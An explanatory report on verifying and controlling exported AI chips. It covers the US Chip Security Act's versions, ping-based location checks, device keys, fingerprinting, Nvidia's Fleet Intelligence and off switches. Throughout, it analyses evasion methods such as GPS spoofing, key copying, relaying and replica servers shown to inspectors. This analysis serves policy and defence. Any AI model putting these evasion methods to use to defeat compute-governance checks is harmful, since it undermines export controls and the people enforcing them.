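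The researchers tested the attack on seven car models and 18 chargers in real locations, though not in every combination. They transmitted from a passing car, from other parking bays and from across a road junction 47 metres away. The attack succeeded every time with less than one watt, and the equipment cost under $1,000. In one test, it stopped three cars charging at almost the same moment. Each driver would have had to unplug, authorise payment again and start a new session. If the signal was already on when a car plugged in, charging did not start.

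TLS can't prevent this, because the messages never arrive. ISO 15118 also requires charging to stop when communication fails, since the charger would no longer receive information about what the battery can safely take. Shielding weakens the interference but doesn't eliminate it, and would require replacing cables that cost about $1,200 each. Köhler and colleagues also suggest letting a session resume automatically when communication returns, if the proximity line shows the plug has stayed in place. This would make a brief attack less disruptive, but a continuous one would still prevent charging.

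They reported the attack to CharIN and to Auto-ISAC, through which carmakers share security information, and withheld their code to give manufacturers time to respond. Two years later, the Oxford group found no charger with modem software newer than the disclosure. The group concluded that the chargers were still vulnerable but did not test the attack on them.

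## Which checks and off switches have been proposed for AI chips, and which are law?

As of early December 2026, no American statute requires an AI chip to report its location or contain an off switch. The nearest candidate is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that Congress was negotiating to include in its annual defence bill. Researchers have proposed a wider range of mechanisms than the bill covers. These mechanisms differ in what the person or machine doing the checking has to trust. Those most similar to EV charging rely, as a charger does, on a physical reading alone.

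### The proposals

Location verification checks whether a chip is where its export licence says it is. Most supporters favour a ping-based check, in which a known server times the chip's signed reply to calculate how far away the chip could be. Satellite positioning is an alternative, but its signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre and are easy to forge, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

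The research organisation RAND proposed offline licences for AI chips in January 2024. An offline licence is a signed permission for limited use, after which the chip stops or slows unless it receives a new one. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group that opposes the idea, each licence would cover a limited amount of processing. RAND also proposed "fixed sets", which would limit the number or types of other chips a chip can communicate with. Companies train large AI models on thousands of connected chips, so a chip confined to a small set would be of little use for that training.

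A remote off switch, or kill switch, lets someone other than the owner stop or slow a chip. An offline licence does this if nobody renews it, while other designs do it on command. In both cases the chip is the verifier, because it must check whether the licence or command is genuine.

Signed reports of use are a form of attestation, in which a chip signs a report with its device key, a secret stored only in that chip. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published a related proposal that would require users to report data about their processing to the manufacturer.

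Outside sensors measure signals such as the electricity use or heat of a chip or a whole data centre. Operators already record power and temperature for each GPU. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, mentions that power patterns could reveal when a company is training a model. In on-site inspection, the oldest method, a person visits the data centre and compares the chips there with the export records.

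| Mechanism | What the verifier trusts | How far the charging comparison applies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sensors | A bare physical reading | Closely, since anything that produces the expected reading passes |
| Satellite positioning | A bare physical reading | Closely, since a forged radio signal gives a false position |
| Ping-based check | A signed message and the time it took | Not to forging the answer; relaying and key copying need separate defences |
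| Signed report of use | A signed message | Not to forging the signature, though a stolen key would still work |
| Remote off switch that waits for a command | A signed message, which the chip checks | Not to forging the command, but blocking it leaves the chip running |
| Offline licence | The absence of a valid licence, which the chip treats as an order to stop | Blocking stops the chip, as it stops a charging session |
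| On-site inspection | A human visit | Not at all |

The table assumes competent design. If an off switch obeyed unsigned commands, those commands would be as easy to forge as the control pilot signal. Signatures help less with sensors than with chips, because a signature only proves which sensor sent a reading, and someone could still give a genuine sensor something false to measure.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

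US export law already requires a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, to send advanced AI chips abroad. According to Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, smugglers usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia through a shell company, then relabel them and ship them to China. Transformer quotes him as saying shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

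Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the bill in May 2025 to close this gap. The official record of the House version lists seven co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces the original text of the bill. It would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" in advanced AI chips before export. The bill defined these mechanisms broadly, to include anything in software, hardware or firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions), as well as physical security. Commerce would also have had a year to study stronger measures, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally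 acquired chips. That study could have led to signed usage reports and remote off switches.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced this text on 26 March 2026. It approved the new version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a page that tracks the bill. In June, Huizenga submitted another version, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), for inclusion in the House's defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version and compares its deadlines with the original. The main changes are as follows:

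| Provision | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification | A mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination | As in March, but only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Compulsory under a rule due within one year | Optional: the rule "may include" them |
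| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due within one year | Due within two years | Due within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them | Commerce "may" require them |
| Clause on kill switches | None | Commerce need not require them | Commerce need not require them |

If the president signed the act in December 2026, the committee's deadlines would fall in December 2027 for the basic requirement, December 2028 for the study, and December 2030 for stronger mechanisms. Commerce could act sooner. Rehman, who supports the bill but has no legal background, suspects that industry pressure produced the longer deadlines.

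#### The accepted mechanisms

The original bill had no list of accepted mechanisms. The House Rules Committee has an intermediate redraft that already includes on-site audits, and Huizenga's amendment names four options:

- "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination";
- "periodic attestations by a United States-headquartered entity", its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that no chips are missing;
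- "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms, or combinations of them, that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The "attestations" here are statements made by a company and involve no device key, unlike the usual kind in computer security. The American company must also keep continuous control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal, which suits a large cloud provider running its own data centre abroad better than a firm that sells chips to customers it doesn't know.

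Audits and company statements require nothing from the chip, so Commerce could implement the act without any chip sending a signal, although newspapers and supporters often describe it as a tracking law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents audits and company statements as a benefit for "air-gapped" data centres, which have no connection to outside networks and couldn't answer a ping.

Under the amendment, Commerce chooses the method and may require mechanisms "that vary by geographical region and by party". It could, for example, demand pings from a new distributor in a country with a smuggling problem and accept yearly statements from a large American cloud company. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, writes instead that companies could choose their own method.

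The wording on pings is loose for a security requirement. It calls for "secure" software or firmware without defining "secure" or requiring the chip to sign its answer with a secret key. Supporters assume chips would sign their answers, because modern AI chips already have such keys, but Commerce would have to require signing in its rules.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones for this reason. The objection is sound, although nothing in the text prevents Commerce from requiring surprise visits.

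#### The duty to report tampering

Under the original bill, a licence holder had to tell BIS about "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Tampering included "efforts to disable, spoof, manipulate, mislead or circumvent" the checks.

The committee changed what triggers a report. Companies would have to inform BIS "whenever chip security mechanisms fail to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for repairs. Evidence of tampering would still count but would no longer be necessary. This matters when an owner blocks the check by disconnecting a chip, which leaves no forged signal to discover. Under the original bill, a chip that stopped responding might not have amounted to credible information, but under the committee's version it would lead to a report.

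Huizenga's amendment would weaken this considerably, because it provides only that Commerce's final rule "may include" the reporting duty. If Commerce left the duty out, a company that learned its chips had stopped responding would have no duty under this section to tell anyone.

#### Kill switches and geofencing

The amendment's rules of construction, which limit how officials and courts may interpret it, provide that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require "any chip security mechanisms that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The examples are "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", where geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The clause also appears to cover an offline licence that stops or slows a chip, since that would hinder its functionality.

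FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes a similar rule in the version that went before the committee in March. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes further, claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The wording does not support this, because it means only that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require them, and a manufacturer could still build one. The same list of rules leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law intact. A court might read the clause more broadly, but its drafters could easily have written a plain ban.

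Under another rule, the section does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so pings would have to rely on keys and circuits already in the chips. The requirements also do not cover chips inside the United States. Outside sensors are not on the list of accepted mechanisms, though Commerce could accept them under the fourth option if they were reliable enough.

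The amendment would also let Commerce suspend the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its existing powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

By mid-July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so lawmakers often attach smaller measures to it. The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of the machines that make them. A spokesperson for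 the Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing firmly rejected "negative content about China" in the draft.

Later that month the House passed its own defence bill, H.R. 8800, as Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced. Submitting an amendment does not put it in the bill, and in November Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described the three chip measures as slated for "possible inclusion". By then a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had increased interest in the measures.

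On 3 December, Politico reported that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, which Politico called "a significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Scott's approval was the last the three bills needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill.

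On 4 December the final text was still not public. Faisal cites a Bloomberg report that congressional leaders might release it within days, and writes that the act would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" of exported chips. If that description is accurate, Commerce could choose between tracking chips and counting them. Faisal does not say whether reporting would be mandatory or whether the clause on kill switches is still in the act.

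Both chambers must still pass the final bill, and the president must sign it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who thinks President Trump will have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because it funds the military. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass.

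Nvidia announced at the end of November that its contracts now require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software.

### The dispute over the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, SIA and other trade groups had asked the House committee for a full technical review before any legislation. They warned that the measures could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals".

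The available cost estimates are low. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers, at about $25,000 each per year. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. By comparison, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The IAPS figures leave out investigating chips that fail the check, which could well cost more than the servers.

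The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more full-time employees to carry out the bill, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Their work would include writing the rules, processing licence applications, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports for Congress. Ten people would have little time to follow up suspicious chips around the world as well, and Transformer describes the bureau's resources as already extremely constrained.

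The critics also thought that 180 days was too short, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. This objection is much weaker now, because the later versions allow a year and the June amendment would not make Commerce require new hardware for location checks. IAPS estimates that companies could introduce the checks through firmware in as little as six months.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries more about security than cost. It argues that any new mechanism gives attackers something to exploit, and that American hospitals, infrastructure operators and armed forces buy the same chips. An attacker who found a flaw could locate sensitive chips, or disable them if they had an off switch. The group compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to read messages. Within a year, a researcher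 at AT&T found a serious design flaw in it, and hardly anyone adopted it.

The group was responding to the original bill, and its fear of a kill switch came from the proposed study of ways to modify smuggled chips. Huizenga's amendment no longer names that study, and it directs Commerce to prioritise cybersecurity when considering stronger mechanisms. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says software that answers pings could not read a customer's data or turn off a chip, so the Clipper comparison is weak. The concern about new flaws is still valid. The amendment exempts chips inside the United States, but a manufacturer might ship the same firmware to every customer.

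The Action Fund also overstates how private location data would be. It says that companies would keep the data to themselves unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering, and that the government would have no live feed. But both the original bill and the June amendment allow Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's "location and current end-user" and to require companies to supply the information. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory because it could later help verify an international treaty.

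Even an accurate location may not reveal who is using a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives the example of a server in Singapore, which could belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. A ping would give the same result for both. The record of end users could help tell them apart, but only if the companies had correct information about their customers.

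Supporters and opponents also disagree about the effect on sales. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that foreign buyers would distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers. The Action Fund expects tracking to help sales, because a government that can check where chips are has less reason to block sales to whole regions. Under both versions of the bill, Commerce would consider looser export rules for chips with the new mechanisms but would not have to adopt them. Dorsey accepts that perfect security may be impossible and argues that making smuggling harder and more expensive is reason enough for the bill.

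Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The dispute is now mainly about whether the proposed checks would work.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately conceded that the proposed measures are technically possible, saying "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

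This is only Foster's memory of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass, but it fits Nvidia's public position. The Action Fund quotes the company saying that software for location checks is "technically feasible to develop", and working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. SIA's objection may also be partly right, since a prototype or a promise from one company does not show that the checks would work reliably on every exported chip. Foster also did not report any assurance from Nvidia that the checks would withstand an owner determined to defeat them.

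## Can a chip's location be faked?

A chip's owner can fake a satellite position with a forged radio signal, because a satellite receiver accepts any signal of the right form, as a charger does when it reads the control pilot. A ping-based check is much harder to fake, because it times a signed answer to a fresh challenge, and no answer can travel faster than light. This protection depends on the chip's device key existing only in that chip.

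### Satellite positioning

GPS satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of several broadcasts. The civilian signal has a published format and no digital signature, so a nearby transmitter can imitate it and make the receiver calculate a false position. In a data centre, the operator who would have a motive to forge the signal also controls the antenna.

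Some newer services offer better protection. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, name Satellite Time and Location and the European system Galileo, which can sign its navigation messages. A signature prevents forgery by showing that a message came from a real satellite, but it does not show where the receiver is. Someone could still record genuine signals in one place and replay them in another, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip may need a secure clock nearby. The owner would also have to install antennas.

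### Timing a signed answer

In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known position, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer.

If the chip is at distance d, the challenge and the answer together travel at least 2d. Light covers about 300,000 km per second, and no signal is faster. The round-trip time t is therefore at least 2d/c, where c is the speed of light, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

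d ≤ c × t / 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid answer after 3 milliseconds (ms). The chip is then at most

300,000 km/s × 0.003 s / 2 = 450 km

away. Shenzhen, where traders have openly sold smuggled chips, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. An answer from there would need at least 2 × 2,600 / 300,000 seconds, or 17 ms. The server can rule out Shenzhen without knowing the chip's exact position.

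An owner can delay the chip's answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than light could carry it. Extra delay enlarges the circle of possible positions, so the chip may look farther away than it is. But a smuggler needs a chip in China to seem near Singapore. The time the chip spends computing its signature also enlarges the circle, adding 150 km to its radius for each millisecond.

Relaying doesn't help the smuggler either. A machine in Singapore could forward the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen and return the signed answer, but the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. The relay attack on Plug and Charge worked because the charging standard allows two seconds for a response. By the same formula, a signer could be up to 300,000 km away and still answer within two seconds.

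#### Tighter estimates and their cost

The limit above uses the speed of light in a vacuum. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, so a verifier who assumes fibre can draw a smaller circle. The 3 ms answer then puts the chip at most 300 km away, and an answer from Shenzhen would take at least 26 ms. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses the fibre speed and calls it conservative. The vacuum limit is more conservative, because radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light and could beat the fibre limit.

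Real internet routes are slower still because cables bend and traffic waits in queues. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which outlines how to implement a 2024 proposal by Brass and Aarne of IAPS, recommends measuring these delays. Landmark servers ping one another over known distances, then fit a curve that gives the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95 percent of the observations below it. The resulting circles are much smaller, but they are statistical estimates.

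This explains an apparent disagreement about whether a chip can be made to look nearer. O'Gara and colleagues, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that it can if the owner has a private connection that is faster than ordinary internet routes. Such a connection removes the delay from detours and congestion that was built into the curve, but not the delay from distance itself. A regulator that wants proof should therefore use the vacuum limit, place servers close enough for that limit to be useful, and treat the tighter estimates as a guide to which chips to examine more closely.

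The vacuum limit can rule out distant countries more easily than it can confirm a particular one. A circle with a radius of 450 km around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be inside all their circles, but timing over the internet will rarely distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. That matters less for export control, where the main concern is whether the chip has reached China.

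### Slow routes and false alarms

A chip that is where its owner says it is can still fail the check if its connection is slow. The 2024 post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives an example from South Korea, where the typical round trip between two of Microsoft's data-centre regions took 10 ms. In that time, a signal could travel up to 1,000 km each way at the speed of light in fibre, or 1,500 km in a vacuum. A circle of either radius around Seoul includes Beijing and Shanghai.

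The post also calculates how quickly a chip must answer a server in Seoul to show that it is not in China or North Korea. The answer must arrive within 2.6 ms to exclude the nearest Chinese territory, which the post puts at about 385 km away, and within 0.25 ms to exclude North Korea, 38 km away. A chip in Busan, some 325 km from Seoul, could not meet even the 2.6 ms limit, because the round trip would take more than 3 ms over a perfectly straight fibre, so it would need a server closer to Busan.

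A 10 ms answer doesn't rule out that the chip is in China, but it isn't evidence that it is there, so treating the answer as a violation would mean accusing honest owners. This risk is greatest in countries with few internet links, where providers sometimes send domestic traffic through a neighbouring country and back.

Repeated measurement removes some of these false alarms. Congestion can only add delay, so the fastest of several answers gives the tightest valid limit on the chip's distance from the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests about 20 pings in a row from each server, with further measurements over hours or days. Only a consistent pattern of slow answers would count as suspicious. Repetition doesn't help if the cable route is always slow, so the regulator would also need either more servers or route information from the internet provider.

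The post on South Korea proposes another remedy. The server would send both an ordinary ping to the chip's network address and a challenge for the chip to sign, then subtract the ping's response time from the challenge's. Congestion on the shared route would cancel out, leaving the signing time and any extra journey to the real chip. But the owner could hide that extra journey by slowing down the ordinary ping, as the post acknowledges. The subtraction would reduce false alarms, but the check would lose its main strength, which is that added delay never helps a smuggler.

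Owners can also slow their answers deliberately, which widens the range of places the chip could be. O'Gara and colleagues say that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden place whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. Mulligan (2025), in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, also treats a very wide range of possible locations as a warning sign. This works if a failed check leads to an inspection, because an honest owner with a bad connection can show the inspector the chip, while a smuggler cannot. It would work badly if a failed check led straight to a penalty.

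### Why the device key must be unique

The timing shows how far away the signer is. It locates the AI chip only if no other device can produce that chip's signature. Anyone who copied the device key could have another device answer from the approved place while the real chip ran elsewhere. The signature and timing would both be correct, so the server would not detect the substitution. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks.

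The timed exchange must also use the key. Most AI chips cannot run the network protocol, so an ordinary processor in the same server handles the connection. *Location Verification for AI Chips* says this processor should only pass on messages that the AI chip has signed. If the processor answered the timed challenges itself, the check would measure the distance to the processor, and the AI chip could be somewhere else. The paper also says newer products that put the processor and the AI chip close together have an advantage.

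#### Distance bounding and the impossibility proof

Stefan Brands and David Chaum described the basic technique in 1993 and called it distance bounding. The verifier sends random bits one at a time, and the device immediately returns each one combined with a bit it chose in advance. The verifier times every exchange. The device signs a record of all the bits afterwards, so the time spent signing does not increase the distance estimate. According to *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game (2012)*, this was the first idea for verifying a position, and later protocols of this kind were provably secure against one attacker but not against several working together.

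In 2009, Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky proved that no protocol can stop colluding attackers if position is the only thing that distinguishes the honest device. For example, several verifiers around a point P might send messages that reach P at the same moment, and a device there must combine the messages and reply to every verifier immediately. The attackers have nobody at P, so they station an accomplice between P and each verifier.

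Each accomplice copies the message it intercepts and sends the copy directly to the others. A direct path is never longer than a path through P, so every accomplice has all the messages by the time an honest reply from P would have passed it. It then computes the reply and sends it on, and each verifier receives the correct answer on time.

The accomplices succeed because they know everything that an honest device at P would know. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography (2010)* notes that the proof holds even if the accomplices cannot solve certain mathematical problems, which is the assumption behind ordinary encryption. Chandran and colleagues avoided this result by assuming that the accomplices can store only a limited part of a very large message, but the 2010 paper describes that limit as hard to justify in practice. Other researchers turned to quantum signals, hoping that the accomplices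 would fail because they could not copy them.

A device key avoids the impossibility proof more simply. The accomplices can intercept every challenge, but they can't sign it, so they have to send it to the real chip and wait for the reply. *Secure Positioning of Mobile Terminals with Simplex Radio Communication* likewise concludes that distance bounding for radio devices withstands colluding attackers as long as the secret keys and random numbers stay protected. If an owner copied the key into several devices, those devices would have the same secret information as the chip, and the proof would apply again, no matter how many landmark servers there were or how precise the clocks were.

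#### Fingerprints in place of keys

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a chip by small manufacturing differences, so the chip stores no secret that someone could copy. Before the chip is sold, the verifier runs a test program on it with many random starting values, called seeds, and records the results. Later, the verifier sends the chip a recorded seed that it hasn't sent before, compares the result with the record and times the response.

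They tested the method on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with ten runs for each of two seeds on every chip, or 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100.

For now, fingerprints are better suited to recognising a chip than to measuring its distance, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds and an error of 1 ms in the expected duration changes the distance limit by 150 km. To keep the error within 150 km, the verifier would have to predict the program's running time to within about 0.03 percent and be sure that no owner could make it run faster. Tee and Happel list this as an unsolved problem. They also have not shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips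 age, heat up or move, or that nobody could simulate a chip well enough to imitate it.

### Demonstrations and accuracy

Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype of a ping-based check "rudimentary", and neither they nor Transformer gives its accuracy. Transformer reports that the prototype used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service, and infers that a full system might not need dedicated machines. Renting servers would save money but might make the check less precise. *Location Verification for AI Chips* warns that some data centres use private networks that add delay, and recommends choosing ones with direct links to local internet providers.

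The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says ping-based checks can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), but it does not connect that figure to the H100 prototype. To confirm that a chip is within 80 km, a server must receive its reply within 0.53 ms if signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, or within 0.8 ms at their speed in fibre. Only a nearby server can receive a reply that quickly.

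Measurements on other rented machines show how much the distance to the nearest server matters. Alpay and Alpay designed their method for customers who suspect that a cloud company has misstated where a GPU is. They timed connections from public measuring points, mostly the worldwide RIPE Atlas network, and checked whether the results would exclude false locations:

| Machine | Measuring points used | Radius of the smallest circle | Result |
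|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machine said to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Nine distant cities excluded; Reykjavik wrongly accepted |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the stated site; all 11 false sites excluded |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the stated site; all 11 false sites excluded |

In the B200 test, the nearest landmark server got its answer in 0.79 ms. Another reported a response time that was physically impossible from its registered position, and Alpay and Alpay discarded that result because it conflicted with the others. A landmark server can therefore give wrong results without being attacked, if its owner has registered the wrong location.

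These tests are weaker evidence about dishonest owners. The timed replies came from the machine's network connection, not the GPU. Alpay and Alpay measured a fingerprint of the GPU separately and combined both results in one record. They argue that this prevents relaying, but the record shows only that nobody altered the measurements afterwards, not that the GPU and the network connection were in the same building. They concede that their method is not tamper-proof and describe it as a check for cooperative hosts.

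Earlier research on locating ordinary computers gives similar figures. *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that located computers in Europe to within 100 km, using 80 landmarks. Sheng and colleagues' *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports locations within 100 km for a large fraction of the area it covered, mainly in the United States. The method also tolerates some dishonest landmarks, which matters because an attacker who controlled a landmark could falsify the measured times without touching the chip. An error of 100 km is small enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but too large to show which side of a restricted border a nearby data centre is on.

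### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers free monitoring software for data centres, called Fleet Intelligence, that reports its chips' location as well as their power use, temperature, errors and configuration. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers install themselves, with an open-source program running on their servers. It became generally available in 2026.

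According to TechInformed's summary of a December 2025 Reuters report, the program infers location from GPU data and the time taken to communicate with servers that Nvidia operates. The location is approximate but good enough to indicate the country. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based location services. That is a loose standard, since those services are usually built on the assumption that the user isn't trying to deceive them.

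The software also groups machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia describes as sets of machines enrolled at the same location. Enrolment records what the operator has declared, so the zones aren't evidence that the software can detect a chip's physical position, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* treats them as such. Nvidia can, however, compare the operator's declaration with delay.

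On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, which rent out its GPUs, would be required to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

The requirement fixes one weakness of the optional version, which is that smugglers could decline to install it. But it does not cover every buyer, and a shell company that resells its chips immediately may never run a cloud service. Legitimate companies have a reason to cooperate. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at a server supplier with a base in Malaysia as saying his company would adopt the tool if that helped customers get approval for GPUs.

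Little is publicly known about how easily a dishonest operator could fool Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* that the software lets customers "prove" where their chips are. Nvidia's announcement gives no figure for location accuracy and no results from tests in which an operator tried to mislead the software. The operator installs the software and controls the computer it runs on. The software is open source, so outsiders can inspect it, but an operator could also run an altered copy.

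Whether an altered copy of the program could fake a location depends on which device signs the timed answer. If the GPU signs a fresh challenge from Nvidia's server, altering the program can only delay or stop the answer. If the program measures and reports the delay itself, or the host computer answers for the GPU, the operator could fake the location. Accounts based on Reuters say the location feature builds on the GPU's confidential-computing functions, which include a device key, but they don't say whether the GPU signs the timed answer.

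Fleet Intelligence does use device keys for attestation, which checks that a GPU is genuine and runs the expected built-in software. *Saturn Cloud's NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a guide from a software vendor, says the tool supports three generations of chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but offers attestation only for the newer two. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips. They have device keys, as the H100 prototype showed, but if the guide is right, Fleet Intelligence does not use those keys to confirm a chip's identity. A location report for an H100 would then depend more on software the operator controls.

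Independent tests could settle these doubts. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the startup Lucid Computing, describes a plan for a government-funded institute to design attacks on Lucid's own verification equipment without showing the company the test plan. One target is to detect an unauthorised move of GPUs. The institute would publish the results even if they were negative.

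### Chips that are switched off

Avellar and Grunewald point out that a ping-based location check works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot detect a diversion during shipping or storage. Smugglers often divert chips at this stage. A register of where each chip should be would narrow the gap, because it would help show which chips never came online at their approved sites, though not where they had gone.

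For this reason they recommend using pings as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspectors can be deceived too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

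Anyone can copy a serial-number sticker, as they can the control pilot signal. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors first check serial numbers, then switch on a sample of chips and ask them to sign a challenge. A replica would fail that test, and the inspector would know where the genuine chips were without timing their answers.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline is meant to show that a chip was already in the country, but it is weak evidence on its own because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. They would therefore require owners to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from another country unnoticed.

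## Could a remote off switch be blocked, forged or misused?

If an off switch waits for a command, the owner can block it by disconnecting the chip. A licence that expires prevents this, because a disconnected chip can't renew it and eventually stops. Signatures make both commands and licences hard to forge, but they do not protect lawful users if a key holder abuses the switch or the service that issues licences fails.

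### Stop commands and renewable licences

A chip with a stop-command switch runs until it receives a signed order to stop. If the chip is smuggled, the smuggler controls its network connection, so the order may never arrive. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) writes that "there is not a reliable way to send an 'off' signal" to chips that are offline, shielded and in unknown locations.

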